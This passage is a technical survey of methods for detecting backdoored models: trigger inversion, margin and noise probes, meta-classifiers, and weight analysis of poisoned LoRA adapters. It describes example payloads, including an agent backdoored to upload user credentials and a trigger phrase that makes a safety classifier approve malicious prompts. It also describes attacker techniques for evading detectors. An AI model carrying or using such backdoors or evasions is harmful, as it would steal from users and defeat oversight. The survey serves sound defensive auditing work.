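Before deployment, a probe is of little use unless another method supplies candidate triggers, as some scanners for language models do. An auditor can then add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the probe's score jumps. Reading the model's answers would often work just as well, but the probe is more useful when the payload is hard to recognise, such as a subtle security hole. The auditor should also test harmless strings that are similarly long and odd, in case the probe responds to any unusual text.

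Auditors can also guess at triggers, such as future dates. But Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger may be the content of a retrieved document, a particular set of tools or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. No list of guesses could cover every possibility.

After deployment, a probe can score every prompt that users send. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes such a probe for AI agents, which uses the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. An operator could hold back any request with a high score. With a threshold that 1% of clean prompts exceed, a service handling 10,000 clean prompts a day would have about 100 false alarms to review. If an alarm were real, the operator would then have a triggered input, and could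 use it to train a better probe of the kind TrojAI tested.

A monitor can also check the model's actions instead of its activations. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Their monitor passes each command through a small classifier and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious commands carried the same payload. This approach doesn't depend on how the backdoor changes the activations, but it covers only payloads that involve a command. It would miss a security hole hidden in code that the model writes as an answer.

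## Testing a classifier by reconstructing its trigger, with a few clean samples or none

An auditor who has no triggered input can try to construct one by trigger inversion. In an image classifier the payload is usually a wrong label, so the auditor can run the inversion for each label in turn, without the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. Language models need a different kind of search, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

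### How Neural Cleanse works

The standard method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is based on the idea that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut to one label. Making a network mistake all other traffic signs for a speed limit sign normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a small sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor for that label. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change that makes the network assign each label to all pictures, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

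A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel. Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, so a 4 by 4 square of ones has size 16.

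For each label $y_t$, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{over the clean images } x \in X$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the suspect model $f$ confidently gives the stamped images the label $y_t$. The second term penalises large masks. During the search, the program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the images receive the label.

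The search usually finds a pattern that reaches this success rate in clean models too, so a reconstructed trigger that works is evidence of a backdoor only if its mask is unusually small.

### The outlier test on ten labels

Suppose a model has ten labels and the search returns masks of sizes 82, 90, 76, 95, 88, 84, 91, 79, 86 and 18. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the median size, which is 85.
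2. Find each mask's distance from the median: 3, 5, 9, 10, 3, 1, 6, 6, 1 and 67. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5.
3. Multiply it by 1.4826, which gives 8.15. For normally distributed data, this factor makes the result an estimate of the standard deviation.
4. Divide each distance by 8.15. The last label scores 67/8.15, or 8.2.

The test flags a label when its mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2, so it flags the last label. The next smallest mask, 76, scores 1.1.

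The test is robust because one extreme value hardly moves the median. The same mask would pull the mean down to 78.9 and push the standard deviation up to 21.0, leaving the mask only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. No value among ten can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, however extreme it is.

A threshold of 2 is fairly lenient. If the sizes of clean masks followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would be small enough to cross it by chance. A clean model with ten labels would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm, and one with 43 labels about a 63% chance. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, but a score of 2.1 is still weaker evidence of a backdoor than a score of 8.2.

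### First results and the cost of many labels

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and the matching clean ones. They trained four of the backdoored models on poisoned images of digits, traffic signs or faces, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two recognised 2,622 people and came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. All the backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2.

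For the four poisoned models, the reconstructed triggers looked much like the real ones. In the traffic sign model, the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner as the real trigger, a square of size 16. In one of the other two models, the real trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image. The smaller pattern set off the backdoor just as well, but an auditor would be wrong to report it as the attacker's trigger.

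Each label needs its own search, so the running time grows with the number of labels. For a model that recognises 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all. The largest models could take up to 17 days. In the 1,283-person model, the test flagged 23 labels besides the infected one.

A faster version reduced the running time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. It first runs the search for every label only until the list of the 100 labels with the smallest masks is fairly stable. It then completes the search for those 100 and for another 100 chosen at random, to measure how large an ordinary mask is. It still found the infected label, with nine false alarms.

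### How many clean samples it takes

The main experiments used the training images, which an auditor rarely has, but half of each test set gave the same verdicts. For a model that recognises 65 public figures, half the test set was 325 images, or about five per person. If the suspect classifier uses a public dataset's labels, the auditor can download that dataset's test images, and otherwise can collect or take similar pictures. The images don't need labels, because the objective uses only the target label.

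With very few images, false alarms become common. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse with ten images per label on CIFAR-10 and one per label on CIFAR-100. It detected between 77% and 97% of backdoors triggered by small patches, but it also flagged 43% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 47% of the clean CIFAR-100 ones. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Neural Cleanse the training data, and it flagged 18% of clean CIFAR-10 models. The additional images may explain the lower rate, but the two groups also trained different models and set their own thresholds.

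### Inputs synthesised from the model

An auditor who has no suitable images can generate substitutes from the model. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect*, do this by model inversion, which adjusts an image $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$1 - f_t(x) + \mathrm{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to label $t$, and the last term is an optional constraint on the image. Repeating this for every label produces a substitute dataset.

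The method then trains a second network, a generator, to turn random noise and a label into a candidate trigger. Training rewards triggers that make the suspect model assign the chosen label to the substitute images, and penalises triggers above a set size. One generator covers all the labels, so they don't each need a separate search. The outlier test is similar to Neural Cleanse's and uses the same threshold of 2, but it measures the spread only among the labels below the median.

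DeepInspect had no misses or false alarms on its main benchmarks, which ranged from ten labels to 2,622, with results averaged over ten runs. But the benchmarks included only five backdoored models, made with the same two attacks used to test Neural Cleanse, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of trigger.

Two later methods don't need realistic images. The data-free detector in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) optimises random images, or even plain noise, and checks how the network's neurons respond for signs of a backdoor. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is meant for maintainers of model-sharing platforms, who cannot collect clean images for every upload.

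According to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), FreeEagle skips the first part of the network and optimises artificial inputs to the later layers to raise each label's score as high as possible. It then flags any label whose score is an outlier. Fu and colleagues report that it outperformed some detectors that use clean data. Neither method did well when other researchers tested it.

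### The largest margin each label can reach

MM-BD also starts from random pixels, but it makes no attempt to reconstruct a trigger. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and chooses the label with the highest. The margin of a label is its logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. For each label $c$, MM-BD searches for the image with the largest margin:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

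where $g_c(x)$ is the logit of label $c$. The program starts from 30 random images, changes each one step by step to increase the margin, and keeps the best result. It uses no mask and assumes nothing about the trigger's size or shape.

The target label of a backdoor tends to have an unusually large margin. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, whereas the trigger is the same or similar in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear model, where the logit of label $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose the model classifies every training image as labelled, with a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a clean image $x_s$ of label $s$, and a poisoned copy with the trigger $v$ added and the label changed to $t$. Then

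$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true label $s$ and then provide a full margin for the false label $t$. The trigger alone therefore favours $t$ over $s$ by at least $2\tau$, twice the minimum margin for a training image. Deep networks are not linear, so this argument gives only an intuition for them.

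To decide whether the largest value, $r_{\max}$, is an outlier, the program fits a gamma distribution to the values for the other labels. With $K$ labels, it computes

$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $H(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$. It flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose that 99.9% of the fitted distribution lies below $r_{\max}$. With ten labels, $p$ is 0.009 and the program raises an alarm. With 200 labels, $p$ is 0.18 and it does not, because one of 200 ordinary values could easily be that high.

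Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 models and 30 backdoored models for each of ten combinations of trigger and source labels. MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of the backdoored models in each combination, counting a detection only if it also identified the right target label. It also flagged 13% of the clean models. It raised no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 labels. Lowering the threshold for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced average detection from 91% to 82%.

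The test took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with five minutes for Neural Cleanse, and about eight minutes for a TinyImageNet model, compared with three hours. It also correctly classified ten clean and ten backdoored models that recognise spoken commands.

A clean model can also have a large margin and set off a false alarm if it was trained with far more examples of one label than of the others. Rebalancing the examples during training reduces the problem.

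### Random noise in the final layers

Yu, Yin and colleagues published a much faster method, HTell, in May 2026. It treats an image classifier as two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of activations, and the head, usually the last layer or few layers, turns those activations into a score for each label. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of activations that the head assigns to the target label, so random activations should land there more often than chance would suggest. HTell tests this as follows:

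1. Run 32 images of random pixels through the backbone to estimate the range of its activations.
2. Generate random activations of a similar kind. For most networks whose activations are never negative, these are uniform between 0 and 1. For the others, they come from a normal distribution centred on zero.
3. Feed them to the head and average the probability it gives each label.
4. Flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. The label with that average is the suspected target.

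In one experiment, the threshold was 0.179 for a house-number classifier with ten labels, where an even split would give each label 0.1. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the threshold was 0.081, where an even split would give 0.023. One architecture needed a different statistic, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives more weight to occasional strong responses.

HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It needs no optimisation and hardly slows down as the number of labels grows. The models covered four datasets and about 13 architectures, including a vision transformer.

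Yu, Fang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, developed a companion method, DFBScanner, that does not run the model. For each label, it computes up to 62 statistics from the weights of the final layer, such as their mean and spread and the label's bias (a constant added to its score). It averages these into one score per label and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models. If the two lists are not similar enough, it flags the model and reports the label with the highest score.

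DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones. Its weakest result was 66%, for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. It takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

HTell and DFBScanner work without data only after someone has calibrated them. Choosing HTell's settings for each architecture required training 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner required 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. An auditor whose model has a different architecture or task would have to do a similar calibration, which is as much work as building a meta-classifier.

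The calibration seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. When Yu, Fang and colleagues calibrated DFBScanner on a random half of the attacks, it still detected between 88% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset. They also tried it without a calibration set, by comparing a batch of models with each other and flagging those least like the rest. Among 126 clean and 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, it found 17 of the backdoored ones with no false alarms. Comparing a batch suits a hub that hosts many similar classifiers better than someone who has downloaded one.

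### How the methods compare

Yu, Yin and colleagues ran the older detectors on their own collection of models after retuning the thresholds. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for CIFAR-10 models, and running times for CIFAR-10 (ten labels) and TinyImageNet (200 labels and larger networks). The last row comes from the DFBScanner paper, which used a slightly smaller set of CIFAR-10 models.

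| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time, 10 labels | Time, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 52.8% | 18.2% | 6 minutes | Over 24 hours |
| Data-free detector of 2020 | 20.0% | 4.5% | 92 seconds | 11 hours |
| FreeEagle | 25.7% | 16.9% | 66 seconds | 30 minutes |
| MM-BD | 31.9% | 26.0% | 16 seconds | 30 minutes |
| HTell | 98.1% | 3.9% | 8 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |
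| DFBScanner | 88.3% | 1.5% | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

MM-BD did far worse here than in the original paper's main comparison, where it detected at least 73% of the models for every attack. In the same paper, it missed some subtler backdoors, including four out of ten in one test where the poisoned images kept their correct labels. The new collection includes many more attacks and architectures, and MM-BD seems sensitive to both. Even with simple patches as triggers, its detection rate ranged from 6% for one combination of architecture and dataset to 95% for another.

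These figures come from researchers comparing rival detectors with their own, and they can vary a lot between papers. On TinyImageNet, both papers used 280 backdoored and 44 clean models, but MM-BD's detection rate was 20% in one and 34% in the other. For the data-free detector of 2020, the rates were 0.7% and 27%. I trust the ranking of the detectors more than the exact rates.

Independent evidence is mixed. In the Rayan contest, MM-BD was only about 60% accurate, while guessing would score 50% if half the models had backdoors. But Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion as a whole to be arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, which used hidden test sets.

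### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor only if its trigger needs a small mask. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic sign model, the test stopped working once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on the size of the masks for clean labels. For handwritten digits, the limit was 18% of the image, and for the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, it was 39%.

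Other triggers have no compact shape. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a trigger can be a change in the style of the whole image. A search for a fixed pattern of pixels will miss it. In the experiments by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse identified only about a third of the CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a faint patch blended into the image. It also flagged 43% of the clean models, so that result is of no practical use. MM-BD found at least 87% of the same backdoored models.

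Some triggers work only on images of one source label, such as a sticker that makes a model misclassify stop signs but no other sign. The standard search looks for a single pattern that works on images of every label, so it may not find a small one. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target labels, which worked in a test on handwritten digits. But this multiplies the running time by the number of labels, and the auditor must know each image's label.

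### Several target labels, or only two labels

An outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose that in the ten-label example, the labels with masks of 82, 90, 76 and 95 also had backdoors, and their masks shrank to 19, 20, 21 and 22. Half the masks would then be small, the median would fall to 50.5, between the two groups, and every label would score below 1. In practice, the test fails with a smaller share of infected labels. It could handle three out of ten for digits, but had great difficulty with more than eight out of 43 for traffic signs. The reconstructed triggers were still correct, so an auditor who looked at them might notice backdoors that the test had missed.

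MM-BD has the same weakness. If every label is a target, it has no clean values left for fitting its distribution. The margins still separated target labels from clean ones almost perfectly when clean models were available for comparison. HTell also switches to a comparison with clean models in this case, using the whole list of label responses, and detected 693 of 700 such backdoors this way.

In a model with two labels, the outlier test can never flag either one. The median mask size is halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it, and each scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. MM-BD would have to fit its distribution to a single value. Someone checking a classifier that sorts scans into healthy and diseased therefore needs a threshold from other two-label models. HTell uses a fixed threshold, but the smallest classifiers in its main tests had ten labels.

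### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who controls the training can suppress the signal that a detector looks for. Against MM-BD, the attacker can penalise a large margin for the target label and reward large margins for the others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a model this way that had an attack success rate of 96% and a $p$ value of 0.34, far above the threshold for detection. The extra training took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for ordinary training, which would not deter a determined attacker.

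HTell is easier to evade. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its head and plant the backdoor in the backbone alone. HTell detected only 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of the traffic sign models backdoored this way, and the attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding the noise into the network one block earlier raised detection to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too. DFBScanner also fails against this attack, detecting 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the traffic sign models.

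### Which method to run first

An auditor should start with Neural Cleanse if there are at least ten clean images per label and the classifier has no more than a few dozen labels. It takes minutes to an hour or so and produces a candidate trigger that the auditor can inspect and test on other images. MM-BD is also worth running because it adds about a minute and may catch triggers that are not patches.

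Without clean images, MM-BD is the natural first choice because it needs no calibration. The stricter threshold of 0.005 makes sense if the auditor would reject a model based on an alarm alone. DeepInspect is an alternative if the auditor wants to examine a reconstructed trigger, but it requires training a generator.

A full run of Neural Cleanse may take days for a model with hundreds of labels. The auditor can run MM-BD first, then use Neural Cleanse only on the labels with the largest margins and on a random sample of the others for comparison.

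The auditor should run HTell and DFBScanner first if calibrated settings exist for the same architecture and dataset, or if there is a large batch of similar models to screen, because both take very little time. But a low score is weak evidence that a model is clean, because an attacker can easily freeze the head, so the auditor should still run the slower searches afterward. For a two-label model, or one where many labels may be targets, the auditor needs other models to compare it with.

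## Meta-classifiers, which need a collection of labelled models

HTell and DFBScanner need hundreds of labelled models for calibration. A meta-classifier makes fuller use of such a collection. Instead of choosing a statistic in advance, the auditor lets a classifier find whatever separates the clean models from the backdoored ones:

1. Train or collect many clean and backdoored models that resemble the suspect model.
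2. Turn each one into a list of numbers of fixed length, its feature vector.
3. Fit a classifier to the vectors and their labels.
4. Compute the same vector for the suspect model and give it to the classifier, which returns a score.

The last step requires no training data or triggered input and can take only milliseconds. The first step takes nearly all the computation. The features can come from the model's outputs on chosen inputs or directly from its weights.

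### Features from the model's outputs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced a method called MNTD. The auditor starts with a small set of clean data, which in their main experiments was 2% of the full training set. From this the auditor trains 2,048 clean shadow models, which differ only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones, each with its own randomly drawn trigger. The mask $m$ and the pattern $t$ work as in Neural Cleanse, but a transparency $\alpha$ lets some of the original input $x$ show through:

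$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

For images, about four in five triggers were squares from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels in a random position, and the rest covered the whole image faintly. The target label and the proportion of poisoned data, between 5% and 50%, were also random.

The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test.

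The features are the model's outputs on ten inputs, called queries. For a classifier with ten labels, that gives 100 numbers. Ordinary images make poor queries because a backdoored model treats them much as a clean one does. Xu and colleagues therefore start from random noise and adjust the queries by gradient descent, at the same time as they train the meta-classifier:

$$\min_{\theta,\;x_1,\dots,x_k}\;\sum_{i} L\Big(\mathrm{META}\big(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_k);\,\theta\big),\; b_i\Big)$$

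Here $f_i$ is a shadow model, $b_i$ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if not, $\theta$ are the weights of the meta-classifier, and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The gradients pass through the shadow models, whose weights the auditor has. The auditor needs only the suspect model's outputs on the finished queries, so the method also works on a model available only through an online service.

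The tests covered images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. Over nine combinations of task and attack, the AUC averaged more than 0.97, with a low of 0.89 for the film reviews. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, at 12 seconds per shadow model, and checking each suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds. A collection of 128 clean and 128 backdoored models was enough for good results. Xu and colleagues also tried using clean models alone and flagging anything unlike them, but this did no better than guessing on two of the nine combinations.

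Kolouri, Saha and colleagues had published a similar idea a few months earlier in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019). Their litmus patterns are also optimised query images, but the classifier applied to the outputs is simpler. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, and used different triggers for training and testing. With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 for digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two architectures trained on traffic signs, and 0.92 for TinyImageNet.

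When Kolouri and colleagues replaced the patterns with ten images of random noise, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.59 on everything except the digits, so most of the detector's performance comes from optimising the patterns. They suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network is likely to respond to some part of it.

### Features from the weights

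A meta-classifier can also work without running the suspect model at all. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat every weight as a possible feature. A network may have tens of millions of weights, far more than there are models to learn from, so most of their procedure consists of making the weights comparable and discarding nearly all of them:

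1. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights.
2. Divide each tensor (the array of weights for one part of the network) by its standard deviation.
3. If the models started from random weights instead, sort the values within each tensor.
4. Fit a classifier to each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate held-out models.
5. Within those, compute the AUC of each weight on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
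6. Fit a logistic regression to these 1,000 numbers.

Sorting is necessary because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Suppose three units in one network have the weights 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3, and another network has the same units in the order 0.3, 0.7, −0.1. The two networks may compute the same function, but their lists of weights differ at every position. After sorting, both lists are −0.1, 0.3, 0.7.

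For traffic sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. When models share a pretrained ancestor, their units stay in matching positions, and sorting discards useful information. For one such architecture, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

It isn't clear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights was almost the same in clean and backdoored models, although one might expect larger weights in a backdoored network because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each tensor separately still reached 64% accuracy, but they had no strong explanation for why it worked, so it is hard to predict when such a method will fail.

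Another TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute, summarised each layer with standard statistics, such as its minimum, mean, norm, rank and largest singular values, and gave these to a random forest or a similar classifier. The table shows the AUC for both approaches and for the best competing entry in the rounds that Huster and colleagues entered. The last column comes from Reese and colleagues.

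| TrojAI round | Linear weight classification | Best competing entry | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 12, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
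| 17, malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malware detection | – | – | 0.72 |

These are strong results, especially because Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round while most competitors tailored theirs. In round 13, however, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Linear weight classification did barely better than guessing, and the only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

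The classifiers can also be confidently wrong. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers more heavily. Lower scores are better, and giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score 0.69. The classifier based on weight statistics scored 0.97 in round 18, although it ranked the models better than chance.

Linear weight classification generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same architecture. Round 9 had nine combinations of language task and architecture, with only about 23 training models for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding the test set, which was three times as large, to the training data brought the average AUC on a separate holdout set to 0.77.

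A third team, from SRI International, let a network learn its own features from the raw weights. For small classifiers of PDF malware, this method reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for hand-designed histograms of the weights. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processor, and language models have far larger layers.

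### Poisoned LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters suit this approach better than whole language models because they take little compute to train and all the adapters for one base model share the same starting point. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data, using the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:" as triggers.

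Their detector looks at one late layer, where the adapter changes four attention matrices. For each one it takes the update $\Delta W = BA$ and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions. It then records five features:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the overall size of the update, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$
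- the share of the largest singular value, $\sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy $-\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, where $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_i \sigma_i$
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme

An update with singular values of 3 and 1 has a largest share of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.56. With values of 2 and 2, the largest share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the update in fewer directions, because it links a simple trigger to a simple response.

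A logistic regression on the 20 features correctly classified all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned test adapters for every base model. With only 50 benign adapters tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test adapters had the same two triggers, the same range of poisoning rates and the same kinds of task as the training adapters, so the result is little evidence that the classifier would detect other attacks. The researchers name the training datasets only for the benign adapters. If the poisoned ones were trained on different data, the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart.

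Another result from 2026 is less encouraging. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that the AUC of a weight statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65 between base models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The adapters classified prompts as malicious or benign, and the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made them call a malicious prompt benign. Lelle didn't train a classifier on the weights, but tested 19 statistics one at a time. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle computed the size of the update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

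$$\frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The standard deviation of these 196 sizes was the best statistic for the smaller model, a version of Qwen 2.5. It was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. For the 7-billion-parameter version, with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, the standard deviations of the two groups overlapped almost completely. The best of the other statistics reached 0.70 and identified only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

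The main reason is that poisoning changed the larger model's adapters less than the random seed did. (The seed determined the starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples were poisoned.) Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that standard deviation in the larger one.

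The comparison is slightly uneven because the 7-billion-parameter group included six adapters with only three or five poisoned examples each, and their backdoors seldom worked. But weak backdoors can't explain the whole fall. The three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96%, yet their average value of the statistic was the same as that of the clean adapters.

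Lelle's result shows that detection based on a single statistic can stop working at 7 billion parameters, even when the backdoor is effective. A classifier trained on several hundred adapters might still succeed by combining many weak signals, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested theirs only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The fall does fit the TrojAI programme's broader conclusion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis performs best on small models when reference sets are available, and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many weight changes, each too small to stand out. It also has more weights to use as features, so the classifier needs more training models to avoid overfitting. Reese and colleagues caution that different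 architectures are not strictly comparable, so size may not account for all of the decline.

They also expect backdoors to be easier to hide when a network is much larger than its task requires. Sorting prompts into two categories uses little of a 7-billion-parameter model's capacity, which may have made Lelle's backdoors especially hard to detect.

### When the suspect model differs from the collection

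An auditor doesn't know how an attacker would have made a backdoor, so the suspect model may differ from every model in the collection. The table compares AUC on test models that resembled the training models with AUC on test models that differed from them in some way.

| What changed | Method | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger triggers in new shapes, CIFAR-10 | MNTD | 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
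| Payload that shifts every label to the next one, CIFAR-10 | MNTD | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor added to a finished model without its training data, CIFAR-10 | MNTD | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shadow models trained on TinyImageNet photographs instead of CIFAR-10 | MNTD | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| New architecture, dogs and cats | MNTD | – | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Trigger of a different size, traffic signs | Litmus patterns | At least 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
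| New type of trigger, pictures of clothing | Linear weight classification, sorted | Over 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.00 |

MNTD worked well on new triggers, payloads and ways of inserting the backdoor. It did worse when the shadow models' training images came from another source, perhaps because the classifier had learned a less accurate representation of clean models. In TrojAI's round 13, both the clean and the backdoored models changed, which may be why linear weight classification failed there after reaching 0.96 in an earlier object detection round.

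In the tests in the table, no classifier was applied to an entirely different task. Reese and colleagues found that detectors for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as language, and that adapting them took the teams considerable work. Some detectors also overfitted to the models of a particular round.

Even a small change to a LoRA adapter can make a detector fail. Lelle's threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it, but detection also depends on the base model. The statistic that worked perfectly for the small Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56 on a Llama model with one billion parameters.

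Four other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to the backdoor has a one in ten chance of separating six adapters perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

The two papers on adapters also disagree about which measurements best identify a poisoned adapter. In Lelle's small Qwen model, the size of the updates worked best, and several measures of concentration performed close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest indicator, while the share of the largest singular value, the entropy and the kurtosis were much stronger. The two studies used different tasks and triggers, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked only at attention matrices, whereas Lelle found the largest changes elsewhere. Poisoned adapters may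 have no general signature for an auditor to look for.

### Attackers who imitate clean models

An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoored model resemble a clean one. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organisers made backdoors harder to detect by fine-tuning clean networks and penalising any departure from the originals. MNTD's AUC was only 0.63, and it was 0.50 in a final round with an even more evasive attack.

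The winning teams still scored above 0.999 in both rounds, so even these backdoors evidently left traces in the networks. But in the main round the competitors could learn from labelled examples of the same attack, which an auditor facing a new attack would not have.

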